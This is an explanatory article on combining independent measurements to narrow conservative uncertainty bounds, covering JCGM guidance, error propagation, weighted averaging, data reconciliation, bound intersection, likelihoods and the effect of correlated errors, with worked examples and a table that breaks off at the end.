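# Combining independent measurements to narrow conservative uncertainty bounds

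## What a conservative bound is and how it is set

A conservative bound is a limit set on an unknown quantity so that the true value is very unlikely to lie on its dangerous side. Engineers and regulators use such bounds when a quantity must stay below some threshold but they can only measure it imperfectly, such as the pressure in a vessel, the mercury in waste water, or the power of a nuclear reactor. Since the reading may be wrong, they act as though the true value were worse than the reading by some margin. The margin costs money or reduces output, so the people who bear these losses would like to shrink it. One way is to measure the same quantity by several different methods and combine the results. Whether the combination justifies a narrower bound depends on where the methods' errors come from and how strongly those errors are correlated.

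Suppose the pressure in a vessel must not exceed 100 bar, and an operator's nine gauge readings average 95 bar. That average is the measured value, and the true value is the pressure in the vessel. The error is the measured value minus the true value. Nobody can know the error exactly. If the operator knew it, they could subtract it from the measured value to get the true value.

### Error, uncertainty and coverage

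The Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement provides the standard vocabulary for this situation. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which represents the main international bodies for measurement and standards, maintains the Guide and published its 2008 text as *Evaluation of measurement data*.

Random error comes from unpredictable variation in the conditions of measurement. It changes from one reading to the next, so averaging reduces it. If single readings have a standard deviation of s, the average of n uncorrelated readings has a standard deviation of s/√n. Systematic error stays the same when the operator repeats the measurement. If a bad zero makes a gauge read two bar low, the average of nine readings will also be two bar low.

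The remaining doubt from both random and systematic error can be expressed as a standard uncertainty (σ), a standard deviation that describes how far the measured value may lie from the true one. For random error, σ is calculated from the scatter of the readings, while for systematic error someone has to judge it from a calibration certificate, a manufacturer's specification or general experience. JCGM gives the two kinds of estimate equal standing, partly because statistics from a short series of readings are less reliable than they appear. A standard deviation calculated from ten readings, for example, is itself uncertain by about 24%.

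Suppose the gauge's readings scatter by 3.6 bar and its calibration is uncertain by 1.6 bar. The average of nine readings has a random uncertainty of 1.2 bar, so the total uncertainty is √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2.0 bar. A thousand readings would cut the random part to about 0.1 bar, but the calibration uncertainty would keep the total at about 1.6 bar.

Whether an error is random or systematic also depends on who is using the number. An error that varied randomly while a laboratory calibrated a reference instrument becomes a fixed offset for everyone who later relies on that calibration.

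Coverage is how often bounds made by a given procedure contain the true value. If the possible errors follow a normal distribution, an interval of two standard uncertainties either side of the measured value, here 91 to 99 bar, has a coverage of about 95%. Only the upper bound matters for the vessel. JCGM (2012), in its guidance on deciding whether a measured item meets a specification, sets one-sided limits at 1.64 standard uncertainties for 95% coverage, 2.33 for 99% and 3.09 for 99.9%. These give upper bounds on the pressure of 98.3, 99.7 and 101.2 bar, so this reading meets the 100-bar limit at 99% coverage but not at 99.9%.

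JCGM defines coverage probability relative to the information available, which differs slightly from a success rate over many measurements. The two agree if the assumed uncertainties and distributions are right. Disputes over narrowing a bound are usually about whether those assumptions are right.

### Three things called a conservative bound

A hard interval must contain the true value, for physical or logical reasons, so a single true value outside it proves it wrong. For example, if a working scale rounds to the nearest gram, rounding cannot have changed the displayed weight by more than half a gram. Using the worst end of a hard interval at each step of a calculation gives a conclusion as certain as the premises.

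A hard interval does not specify where inside it the true value lies, so converting an interval of ±a into a standard uncertainty (σ) requires an assumption about the distribution. If every value inside is equally likely, σ is 0.58a. If values near the middle are more likely and the distribution is triangular, σ is 0.41a. If the ends are the three-sigma limits of a normal distribution, σ is 0.33a. The limits of many supposedly hard intervals are also less strict than they appear. In one of JCGM's examples, a handbook states that the error in a value "should not exceed" a certain figure, which is an assurance from the handbook's compilers rather than a consequence of physical law.

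By contrast, a statistical limit with stated coverage, such as 98.3 bar at 95%, means that over many measurements of this sort, about one true value in twenty will lie above its limit, with no cap on how far above. A single true value above its limit cannot refute the stated coverage, but a long record of cases can. Very high coverages are the least trustworthy, as JCGM warns, because they depend on the extreme ends of the distribution, which people usually know least about.

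A margin fixed by rule or judgement has no stated probability of being too small. One example was the two per cent allowance on reactor power in US safety analyses. Another is the set of default assumptions that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses to fill gaps in the science when it estimates a health risk. Some members of a National Academies committee held that the EPA should test each default against two equally important standards: whether it is scientifically plausible, and whether it tends to protect public health where the science is uncertain. A default can meet both standards even if nobody can say how often it will prove too lax.

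Compliance with a margin of this sort shows only that someone followed the rule and, if the rule is old, that the margin has been large enough to cover the errors that occurred in that time. A standard uncertainty (σ) cannot be derived from it, so an engineer who halves a 2% regulatory margin has no basis for calling the result σ. Some calibration laboratories report intervals with "at least" 95% confidence, and JCGM says that even these cannot be converted into a σ without knowing how the laboratory calculated them.

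### Adding up several errors

Most measured quantities depend on several inputs, each with its own error. Write the result as y = f(x₁, x₂, …) and let cᵢ be the amount by which y changes for a small unit change in the input xᵢ. Small errors in the inputs then produce an error in y of roughly c₁Δx₁ + c₂Δx₂ + …. Squaring this sum and averaging over the possible errors gives the first-order law of error propagation:

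σ_y² = Σᵢ cᵢ²σᵢ² + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ cᵢcⱼρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ

The correlation between the errors in two inputs is ρᵢⱼ. It ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the errors vary together. Each product ρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ is a covariance. The law is called "first-order" because it treats f as a straight line over the range of the errors, so a strongly curved f needs further terms. JCGM (2023), a newer introduction to the guides, still refers readers to the 2008 text for the law.

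Suppose a result has three error components of 1% each, all with c = 1. If all three errors are as large as they can be and in the same direction, they add up to 3%. Applying the law with every correlation at zero instead gives the square root of the sum of the squares, √(1² + 1² + 1²), or about 1.73%. The gap widens with the number of components, since the worst-case sum of n equal errors grows as n and the root-sum-square only as √n.

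The smaller figure relies on the errors partly cancelling, because when one is high, each of the others is as likely to be low as high. If all three errors come from one cause and always move together, each correlation is 1, the covariance terms must be included in full, and the law itself gives 3%. In JCGM's example, ten 1,000-ohm resistors are each calibrated against the same standard resistor, which is uncertain by 0.1 ohm, and then connected in series. Root-sum-square gives an uncertainty of 0.32 ohm for the series, but the correct value is 1 ohm because any error in the standard affects all ten calibrated values equally.

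The law combines standard deviations, or equal multiples of them, but not other kinds of limits. The same two totals carry very different risks depending on what "1%" means. The table gives the chance that the total error exceeds each total in either direction, assuming all errors are uncorrelated.

| What each "1%" stands for | Total error beyond 1.73% | Total error beyond 3% |
|---|---|---|
| A hard limit, with all values inside equally likely | 8.5% | 0 |
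| Two standard uncertainties of a normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.05% |
| One standard uncertainty of a normal distribution | 32% | 8.3% |

Adding uncertainties gives a guaranteed bound only if each one is itself a guaranteed bound. In the bottom row, the error falls outside the sum of three standard uncertainties about one time in twelve, so that sum is not a worst case.

### How caution compounds, and what it costs

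The middle row shows the opposite fault. Each component there was within its 1% bound about 95% of the time, but the 3% total fails only about once in 1,900 cases. Nobody chose that failure rate, which results from adding three bounds that were each set conservatively.

The effect is stronger where quantities multiply. An estimate of health risk, for example, multiplies concentration in the soil by amount swallowed, years of exposure and potency. Suppose three such factors are independent and lognormally distributed (their logarithms follow a normal distribution), each with a typical spread of a factor of two either way. An analyst who sets each factor at its own 95th percentile gets a result about 31 times the central estimate, but the true 95th percentile of the product is only about 7 times the central estimate. With five factors, the analyst's result is 23 times the true 95th percentile.

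Burmaster and Harris, in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* (1993), accused the EPA of this in its programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites. The agency had decided that no more than 5–10% of the people potentially exposed should face a risk above its goal after a clean-up. They argued that it then issued guidance whose cautious assumptions compounded so much that clean-ups would have to achieve far more protection than the goal required. A 1991 article published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained more broadly that risk assessments often exceed the risk to the average exposed person by orders of magnitude. An estimate meant to protect highly exposed people should exceed the average, so this argument is weaker than Burmaster and Harris's, which compares the EPA's methods with its own target.

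Too much caution also does harm, which is easy to overlook. JCGM gives the example of a factory whose resistors must lie within 0.2 ohm of 1,500 ohms. Ninety of every hundred it makes meet this requirement. The factory inspects them with a meter whose standard uncertainty is 0.04 ohm and accepts only those that measure at least 0.02 ohm inside the limits. It ships 84, of which 83 are good, so the share of bad resistors among those shipped falls from 10% to about 1%. But seven of the 16 it rejects are good. If the meter and production line stay the same, moving the acceptance limits to reduce one kind of mistake increases the other.

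For this reason, JCGM objects to building caution into the uncertainty itself. It wants a realistic σ first and then, where safety requires one, an openly stated multiplier that later users can undo. Safety margins compound most easily when they are hidden, because each analyst adds one to a figure that already includes someone else's.

The Guide partly acknowledges a difficulty with this advice. An unrecognised systematic effect contributes to the error but cannot be included in the calculation of σ. Nor does σ allow for blunders in recording or analysing the data. JCGM recommends that anyone who suspects an offset describe it by a probability distribution and include it with the other components, but this cannot account for errors that nobody has thought of.

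A generous margin fixed by rule may already cover errors that nobody has listed. Suppose a regulator requires 3% and an engineer shows that the listed errors combine to 1.73%. The remaining 1.27% may be unnecessary, or it may be the only protection against a fouled sensor or a wrong constant in the software. The engineer cannot tell which from the list of known errors, but other evidence can help, such as a record of how far off earlier measurements were, or a second instrument that works on a different principle.

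### Better knowledge and more risk

JCGM describes a common way of setting a margin, the guard band, which is a strip just inside the limit where a measured value counts as a failure. Its width is w = rU, where U is twice the standard uncertainty and r is a multiplier that the decision-maker chooses. The margin can therefore shrink because the uncertainty falls or because the decision-maker chooses a smaller r. For the pressure vessel, with σ = 2 bar and r = 1, the guard band is 4 bar wide and the operator may run at any measured pressure up to 96 bar. At a reading of 96 bar, the chance that the true pressure exceeds 100 bar is 2.3%, if the errors are normally distributed and little else is known about the pressure.

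If a better calibration reduces σ to 1 bar, the guard band shrinks to 2 bar. The operator may then run at 98 bar, and the chance of being over the limit at that reading is still 2.3%. Alternatively, the operator can keep the old gauge and lower r to one half. This also shrinks the guard band to 2 bar and raises the permitted reading to 98 bar, but the chance of being over the limit there is now about 16%, so the same gain in output comes entirely from accepting about seven times the risk.

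Accepting more risk may be reasonable if the people who bear it agree and the old margin was much larger than needed. It becomes a problem when the added risk is presented as better knowledge of the instrument. An operator who claims a σ of 1 bar for a gauge whose real σ is 2 bar will report a risk of 2.3% when the actual risk is 16%. Replacing a worst-case sum of 3% with a root-sum-square of 1.73% can hide added risk in the same way. The narrower figure reflects knowledge of the instrument if records show that the three errors vary independently, but if this is only assumed, the new risk is unknown.

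## How combining measurements narrows a bound

An operator who cannot improve the gauge can lower σ by adding a second one. Suppose a gauge of a different make, calibrated at a different laboratory, also averages 95 bar with a standard uncertainty of 2 bar. If the two gauges' errors are uncorrelated, the average of their readings has a standard uncertainty of 2/√2, or 1.41 bar. The upper bound at 99.9% coverage then falls from 101.2 bar to 99.4 bar, which is below the vessel's 100-bar limit.

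Averaging is the simplest of four common methods for combining measurements. An analyst can also adjust readings until they obey a physical law, take the tightest of several bounds, or multiply the probabilities of the individual results. These methods require different knowledge about the errors, and those that assume more usually narrow the bound more.

### Inverse-variance weighting

A plain average works badly when one instrument is much more precise than the other. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Final Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* gives an example in which two meters measure the flow in the same pipe. Meter A reads 245 kg/s with a 95% interval of ±50 kg/s, and meter B reads 250 kg/s with an interval of ±12.5 kg/s. The plain average has an interval of ±25.8 kg/s, about twice as wide as meter B's, so using meter B alone would be better than averaging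 the two.

A weighted average avoids this. Let the combined value be wx₁ + (1 − w)x₂. If the errors are uncorrelated, the law of error propagation gives its variance (the square of its standard uncertainty) as w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂². This is smallest when w = σ₂²/(σ₁² + σ₂²), which gives each measurement a weight proportional to 1/σ². Putting that weight back into the formula gives

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

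Each further measurement adds its own 1/σ² to the right-hand side. For the NRC's two meters, the weighted average is 249.7 ± 12.1 kg/s, an interval slightly narrower than meter B's. For two measurements with uncertainties of 1.0% and 0.5%, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and 1/σ² = 1 + 4 = 5, so the combined uncertainty is 0.447%. Adding the 1.0% measurement reduces the uncertainty by only about a tenth. A second measurement at 0.5% would have reduced it to 0.354%.

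Physicists call the result a best linear unbiased estimate. *BLUE* (2020), which describes software for computing it, defines "best" as having the smallest variance and "unbiased" as averaging out to the true value over many repetitions. Neither property guarantees that a particular combined value is more accurate than a single reading. With normally distributed errors of 1.0% and 0.5%, the combined value lies further from the truth than the better instrument's reading about 42% of the time. The NRC's staff similarly knew of no first principle that would make the error smaller every time plant measurements were combined, and they asked for validation data.

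The formula also does not use the readings themselves, so it gives 0.447% whether the two measurements agree perfectly or differ by 10%. The reliability of the result depends on the stated uncertainties and on the assumption that the errors are uncorrelated. JCGM (2008) allows an analyst to treat a covariance as zero if the measurements come from separate, independent experiments, if one of the quantities is effectively constant, or if there is too little information to evaluate it. Using the last of these conditions is risky for a safety bound because it gives the narrower figure when the analyst knows least about the errors.

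Percentage uncertainties always bias the combined value downwards, which can make an upper bound too low. Suppose the true value is 100 and two equally good instruments, each uncertain by 10% of its reading, read 90 and 110. Their stated uncertainties are then 9 and 11, so the low reading gets more weight and the combined value is 98. *The bias of the unbiased estimator* (2014) studies a remedy that repeats the calculation, each time working out the uncertainties from the latest combined value. In this example, the first repeat gives both readings the same uncertainty, and the combined value becomes 100.

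### Least squares under a conservation law

Measurements of different quantities can also narrow one another's bounds if a physical law connects the quantities. Data reconciliation does this by adjusting the readings as little as possible, relative to their uncertainties, to make them satisfy the law.

*Process Data Reconciliation in Nuclear Power Plants* (Langenstein and Jansky, 2003) gives the example of a pipe that splits into two. The meter on the main pipe reads 500 tonnes per hour, and the meters on the branches read 245 and 250. Each reading has a 95% interval of ±5%. Mass is conserved, so the branch flows should add up to the main flow, but the branch readings total 5 tonnes per hour less than the main reading.

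Call the readings x₁, x₂ and x₃, with the main pipe first, and the adjusted flows y₁, y₂ and y₃. Least squares looks for the adjusted flows that minimise

(y₁ − x₁)²/σ₁² + (y₂ − x₂)²/σ₂² + (y₃ − x₃)²/σ₃²

subject to y₁ − y₂ − y₃ = 0. The standard technique is to subtract 2λ(y₁ − y₂ − y₃) from the sum, where λ is an unknown constant called a Lagrange multiplier, and then set the derivative with respect to each y to zero. This gives

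y₁ = x₁ + λσ₁²,  y₂ = x₂ − λσ₂²,  y₃ = x₃ − λσ₃²

Let d = x₁ − x₂ − x₃ be the imbalance and S = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² the sum of the variances. Substituting the three expressions into the conservation law gives λ = −d/S, and therefore

y₁ = x₁ − dσ₁²/S,  y₂ = x₂ + dσ₂²/S,  y₃ = x₃ + dσ₃²/S

The 5-tonne imbalance is divided among the meters in proportion to their variances. Dividing the half-widths of the 95% intervals by 1.96 and squaring the results gives variances of 162.7, 39.1 and 40.7, which add up to 242.4. The main meter's share is therefore 67%, and the branch meters' shares are 16% and 17%.

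The new uncertainties follow from the law of error propagation. The adjusted main flow is a weighted average of x₁ and x₂ + x₃, and its variance is σ₁²(1 − σ₁²/S). The same formula holds for each branch with its own σ.

| Pipe | Reading (t/h) | 95% interval | Adjusted flow (t/h) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 500 | ±5.00% | 496.64 | ±2.89% |
| Branch 1 | 245 | ±5.00% | 245.81 | ±4.56% |
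| Branch 2 | 250 | ±5.00% | 250.84 | ±4.55% |

The main pipe's interval has shrunk by more than two fifths without a second meter, because the branch readings also measure the main flow. By conservation of mass, the main flow equals the sum of the two branch flows. The branch readings add up to 495, with a variance of 39.1 + 40.7 = 79.7 (added before rounding). An inverse-variance weighted average of the main meter's 500 and the branches' 495 gives 496.64 with an interval of ±2.89%, exactly the least-squares answer. The branches gain less because their indirect measurements are imprecise. For example, subtracting branch 2 from the main flow measures branch 1 with a variance of 203, compared with 39 for its own meter.

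A power-plant model can contain hundreds of readings and many laws. If the laws are linear, an analyst can write them as Ay = 0, where y is the vector of adjusted readings and the matrix A has one row for each law. The solution is y = x − VAᵀ(AVAᵀ)⁻¹Ax, where x is the vector of original readings and V is their covariance matrix. Conservation of energy is not linear, because it multiplies flows by heat contents, so the analyst has to approximate it with a linear equation near the operating point.

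This method assumes that the law holds exactly. If a leak between the main meter and the branches carries off 10 tonnes per hour, the branches carry less than the main pipe. Least squares treats the difference as meter error and lowers its estimate of the main flow by an average of 6.7 tonnes per hour, while the stated interval stays at ±2.89%. A tank slowly filling between the meters has the same effect. As the NRC points out, every added constraint lowers the calculated uncertainty of the readings it involves. This reduction is the same whether or not the constraint is true, so someone has to check the pipework.

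### Intersecting bounds

Sometimes an analyst has only the bounds. Suppose two methods each give a 95% upper bound on the same quantity, and the analyst adopts the lower one. This is an intersection because it keeps only the values that both bounds allow.

Intersecting two statistical bounds reduces coverage, unlike intersecting two hard limits. The smaller of two upper bounds is wrong whenever either bound is wrong. If two 95% bounds fail independently, both hold with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the smaller one fails 9.75% of the time.

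Without independence, the chance that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of the two separate failure rates, 10%. Statisticians call this the union bound, or Bonferroni's inequality. The sum counts twice any case in which both bounds fail, and *Conformal prediction regions for dependent censored lifetimes* (2026) notes that it overstates the chance of at least one failure exactly when failures can coincide. Two independent bounds both fail 0.25% of the time, which is the difference between 10% and 9.75%. For two sets that each have exactly 95% coverage, Gasparin and Ramdas (2024), in *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote*, give the full range of their intersection's coverage as 90% to 95%.

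To keep 95% coverage however the errors are related, the analyst must set each bound at 97.5% before intersecting the bounds. With normal errors, this moves each bound from 1.645 to 1.960 standard uncertainties above its measured value. Knowing that the errors are independent would reduce that distance only slightly, to 1.955.

The intersection can still be narrower than a single bound, because the lower of two measured values tends to fall below the truth. With σ = 1, it is 0.564 below on average, so the intersected bound is on average 1.960 − 0.564 = 1.396 above the truth, compared with 1.645 for a bound from one measurement and 1.645/√2 = 1.163 for a bound from the average of both. The table extends the comparison to more measurements, all with independent normal errors and σ = 1. Its last column gives the failure rate of the averaged bound if the errors are in fact identical.

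| Measurements | Averaged bound, mean distance above truth | Intersected bound, mean distance above truth | Averaged bound's failure rate if errors are identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.645 | 1.645 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.163 | 1.396 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.736 | 1.163 | 23% |
| 10 | 0.520 | 1.037 | 30% |

Intersecting five bounds does only as well as averaging two measurements. Averaging does better because it assumes that the errors are independent and will partly cancel. If the errors are identical, nothing cancels, and the 95% bound from averaging ten measurements fails 30% of the time. The intersected bound still fails no more than 5% of the time, but with two measurements this requires setting each bound at 97.5%, which makes each one looser. When the errors are strongly correlated, the lower of the two measurements is hardly lower than either, so using it doesn't make up for the looser bounds.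 Above a correlation of about 0.69, the intersection of two bounds is on average looser than one bound set at 95%.

The analyst does not have to split the permitted 5% equally between the bounds. *Short and Simple Confidence Intervals* (2021) intersects a standard one-sided bound, set at 95.5%, with another that is tighter in some circumstances. The resulting bound is on average at most about 3% further from the truth than an ordinary 95% bound, and it can be much closer. The method also uses what is known about the dependence between the two bounds to make a smaller correction than Bonferroni's.

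The union bound's guarantee weakens as sources are added. Twenty 95% bounds might each fail on different occasions, so the union bound guarantees nothing about their intersection. Gasparin and Ramdas study a majority vote, which keeps every value that more than half of the intervals contain. Its coverage is at least 90% for any number of 95% intervals, however dependent. On average, no more than 5% of the intervals miss the true value, so half or more of them can miss it no more than 10% of the time. For an odd number of upper bounds, the vote picks the median bound. It protects against a few bad sources, but an analyst who needs a guaranteed 95% must set every bound at 97.5%. With equally precise normal measurements, the median of those bounds lies 1.960 standard errors above the truth on average, which is looser than a 95% bound from one measurement alone.

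### Multiplying likelihoods

A bound or a standard uncertainty summarises a measurement, and the summary can lose information. The likelihood keeps it. For each possible value θ of the unknown quantity, the likelihood is the probability of obtaining the observed result if θ were the true value. If two results are independent once θ is fixed, the probability of obtaining both is the product of their likelihoods. Bayes' theorem then gives

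p(θ | x₁, x₂) ∝ p(θ) × p(x₁ | θ) × p(x₂ | θ)

p(θ) is the prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst knew before the measurements. The left-hand side is the posterior, which describes what the analyst knows after them. The 95% upper bound is the value below which 95% of the posterior probability lies.

When both errors are normal, each likelihood is a bell curve in θ. Multiplying the two curves adds their exponents, so the product is another bell curve. It is centred on the inverse-variance weighted average, and its variance σ² satisfies 1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂². The two rules therefore agree under a flat prior, which treats all values of θ as equally likely.

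Inverse-variance weighting and multiplying likelihoods give different results when the errors are not normal. Suppose a type of relief valve opened correctly in all of 100 bench tests and all of 200 demands in service, and an engineer wants an upper bound on p, its probability of failing to open. Inverse-variance weighting is useless here because neither record contains a failure, so the estimated standard deviation is zero in both. The likelihoods are (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ and (1 − p)²⁰⁰, and their product is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. With a flat prior on p, the 95% upper bound is 2.9% from the bench tests, 1.5% from the service record and 0.99% from both. Intersecting two 97.5% bounds would give a looser bound of 1.8%.

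This gain depends on p being the same in both records. If bench tests are gentler than service, they measure a different and probably lower failure probability, and the engineer should not multiply the likelihoods as if p were the same in both. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016) calls combining likelihoods the most rigorous approach, but adds that the full likelihoods of individual measurements are often unavailable. Many published results give only a value and its uncertainty.

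A normal prior has the same effect as one more measurement, so a prior shared by several results should be counted only once when they are combined. Suppose two teams both start from a prior of 90 ± 2 bar for the pressure in a vessel, and each then takes an independent reading of 95 ± 2 bar. Each team publishes a posterior of 92.5 ± 1.4 bar. Multiplying the two posteriors gives 92.5 ± 1.0 bar and a 95% upper bound of 94.1 bar, but this counts the shared prior twice. Combining both readings with a single copy of the prior gives 93.3 ± 1.2 bar and an upper bound of 95.2 bar.

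### What happens to deliberately cautious inputs

Reported measurements often already include a margin of caution, and its effect on the combined result depends on where it was added. The safest place to add it is the standard uncertainty. Suppose the stated uncertainties s₁, s₂, … are at least as large as the true uncertainties σ₁, σ₂, … and the errors are uncorrelated. The combined value then has a stated variance of w₁²s₁² + w₂²s₂² + …, and its true variance, w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + …, cannot be larger. The combined uncertainty therefore stays conservative, whatever weights the inflated uncertainties produce.

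Conservative uncertainties can still make the combined estimate less accurate. If two measurements have true uncertainties of 1.0% and 0.5% but both are stated as 1.0%, they get equal weights. The combined estimate then has a stated uncertainty of 0.71% and a true uncertainty of 0.56%, so the stated figure is conservative, but the estimate is less accurate than the better measurement alone. Correlation can also make the combined uncertainty too small, even when the individual uncertainties are overstated. If two measurements have identical errors of 1.0%, each stated as 1.2%, combining them as if they were independent gives a stated uncertainty of 0.85%, but the true uncertainty is still 1.0%.

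Using the wrong factor to convert between a standard deviation and an interval can be cautious in one direction and lax in the other. The NRC considers an interval estimated from 100 readings that should contain 95% of all possible readings, with 95% confidence. The correct half-width is 2.234 standard deviations, because the standard deviation is itself an estimate. Dividing that half-width by 1.96 gives too large a standard deviation, which is cautious, but multiplying the standard deviation by 1.96 gives too narrow an interval.

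Averaging does not reduce a safety margin already added to each estimate. The weights in an unbiased average add up to one, so if every laboratory adds 3 bar to its reading to be safe, the average is also 3 bar too high, however many laboratories take part. The random scatter shrinks, so the margin grows relative to it. Averaging two independent 95% upper bounds with equal normal errors gives a 99% bound, and averaging four gives a 99.95% bound. Burmaster and Harris complained of this compounding of caution. The bound does not narrow, since it still lies 1.645σ above the truth on average, where σ is the standard deviation of each measurement's error. However, if the errors are jointly normal, the averaged bound keeps at least 95% coverage whatever their correlation.

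A shift that is cautious for one quantity may be unsafe for another. Suppose an engineer in the split-pipe example raises the reading on branch 1 by 4 tonnes per hour, because too high a flow there would be dangerous. After reconciliation, the estimate for branch 1 rises by 3.4 tonnes per hour and the estimate for the main pipe by 2.7. The estimate for branch 2 falls by 0.7, even though the engineer didn't adjust its reading. The NRC's staff warned that moving a mean often changes an answer without making it more conservative, and can itself introduce a systematic error.

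Choosing among bounds after seeing them makes the result less conservative. If an analyst has five independent 95% upper bounds and reports the lowest as a 95% bound, it will be too low 23% of the time. Choosing the more precise instrument before reading either one is harmless, because the choice cannot depend on the errors in the readings. Similarly, Gasparin and Ramdas allow an analyst to give some intervals more weight than others in a vote, but the analyst must fix the weights before seeing the intervals.

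Analysts can abuse the choice between rules in the same way. With two independent and equally precise measurements, an analyst can calculate a 95% upper bound from each one and a third from their average. Each bound is valid alone, but an analyst who always reports the lowest will report a bound that is too low about 11% of the time. In data reconciliation, the analyst also chooses which constraints to include. The method runs with any number of them, and the NRC's staff found no established basis for choosing. An engineer who tries several sets and keeps the one with the most convenient answer has made the same kind of selection, and the calculated uncertainty will not account for it.

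## When errors are shared

Adding a second gauge lowered the upper bound on the vessel's pressure to 99.4 bar, assuming the two gauges' errors were uncorrelated. But suppose the two laboratories that calibrated the gauges used the same reference standard, and its uncertainty accounts for the whole 1.6 bar of calibration uncertainty in each gauge. Averaging then reduces only the random part, from 1.2 bar to 0.85 bar. The average has a standard uncertainty of √(1.6² + 0.85²), or 1.81 bar, instead of 1.41 bar. The 99.9% upper bound becomes 100.6 bar, which is over the vessel's limit.

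### Four meanings of independence

People call two measurements independent when different teams made them, when they use different physical methods, when their errors are uncorrelated, or when they are conditionally independent given the true value. Conditional independence means that someone who already knew the true value could learn nothing about one reading from the other. The readings themselves should be correlated, since two good gauges on the same vessel both rise and fall with the pressure.

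The rules for combining measurements require uncorrelated errors or conditional independence. Using a different team or method may help meet these conditions but cannot guarantee either.

Teams often rely on each other's results. Suppose team A estimates the pressure at 95 ± 2 bar and sends the figure to team B, which has no gauge and passes it on as its own. If A then averages the two reports as though they were independent, its stated uncertainty falls to 1.41 bar without any new measurement. This happens routinely in networks of robots and sensors that exchange estimates. Zamani, Trumpf and Manzie (2023), in *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods*, point out that once a stated uncertainty is too small, later measurements get too little weight to correct the estimate. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, warns that the assumption of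 independent errors fails routinely when several machines observe a shared world.

Different physical methods can share an input. For example, one meter on a steam pipe may measure the steam's speed and another the drop in pressure across a narrowing, but both need the steam's density to calculate mass flow. The flow is proportional to density in the first calculation and to its square root in the second, so a density 1% too high makes the first result 1% too high and the second about 0.5% too high. A shared correction has the same effect. In an example from JCGM, a laboratory uses the same thermometer to correct two quantities for temperature, so any error in the thermometer affects both.

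Uncorrelated errors can still depend on each other. Suppose a nearby pump vibrates on one day in ten and raises the scatter of both gauges from 1 bar to 5 bar, but the direction of one gauge's error is still independent of the other's. The errors then have zero correlation, and the usual formula gives the right standard uncertainty for the average of the two readings. But each gauge reads low by more than 4 bar about 2.1% of the time, and both do so together about 0.45% of the time. Multiplying the two rates as if the errors were independent gives 0.045%, a tenth of the actual rate. Zero correlation does imply independence when the errors are jointly normal.

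A common cause is a single fault or false assumption that makes several measurements wrong together. If the resulting error is rare but large, a correlation describes it poorly. Suppose all the gauges run the same software, and there is a 1% chance that it contains a wrong constant that makes every reading 10 bar too low. The gauges' other errors are uncorrelated and are 2 bar in size. The 99.9% bound from averaging two gauges fails about 1.1% of the time, because it nearly always fails when the constant is wrong. Averaging ten gauges gives a much tighter bound, but it also fails 1.1% of the time. Adding more gauges with the same software cannot bring the failure rate below the 1% chance of the fault.

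### What correlation does to an average

Let n measurements have the same standard uncertainty σ, and let every pair of errors have the same correlation ρ. The variance of their average is 1/n² times the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are n variances, each equal to σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Therefore

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²]/n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

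When ρ is positive, each error behaves like the sum of a shared part with variance ρσ² and a separate part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging n measurements divides the variance of the separate parts by n but leaves the shared part unchanged, so the uncertainty of the average cannot fall below σ√ρ, however many measurements there are. The table gives the uncertainty of the average when each measurement has an uncertainty of 1%.

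| Correlation | 2 measurements | 5 measurements | 10 measurements | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.707% | 0.447% | 0.316% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.742% | 0.529% | 0.436% | 0.316% |
| 0.5 | 0.866% | 0.775% | 0.742% | 0.707% |
| 0.9 | 0.975% | 0.959% | 0.954% | 0.949% |

Even a weak correlation matters when there are many measurements. At ρ = 0.1, an unlimited number of them does only as well as ten with uncorrelated errors, and at ρ = 0.5, only as well as two.

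Negatively correlated errors partly cancel when measurements are averaged. If two measurements each have an uncertainty of 1% and ρ = −0.5, their average has an uncertainty of 0.5%, which is lower than if the errors were independent. For example, someone using a balance with slightly unequal arms can weigh an object once in each pan. The unequal arms make one result too high and the other too low by almost the same amount, so averaging nearly removes this error. But shared standards, inputs and corrections usually push errors in the same direction, which can make a bound that assumes independence too narrow.

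### When a second meter makes the estimate worse

Consider again the two meters with uncertainties of 1.0% and 0.5%. Inverse-variance weighting gives them weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and a combined uncertainty of 0.447%, if their errors are uncorrelated. If the correlation is in fact 0.5, the law of error propagation has a third term:

0.2² × 1.0² + 0.8² × 0.5² + 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.28

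The true uncertainty is √0.28, or 0.529%. The better meter alone has an uncertainty of 0.5%, so combining the measurements made the estimate slightly worse, even though the reported uncertainty is more than a tenth lower than the better meter's. An upper bound set for 95% coverage fails 8.2% of the time, and one set for 99.9% fails about 0.45% of the time, more than four times the intended rate. With these weights, the combined estimate is worse than the better meter at any correlation above 0.31.

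An analyst who knows the correlation can choose better weights. Minimising the variance with the covariance term included gives the first meter a weight of

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

and the combined value a variance of σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂). The table compares these best weights with the weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

| True correlation | Best weight for the 1.0% meter | Uncertainty with best weights | Uncertainty with weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
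|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.447% | 0.447% |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.489% | 0.498% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.500% | 0.529% |
| 0.9 | −0.57 | 0.368% | 0.587% |

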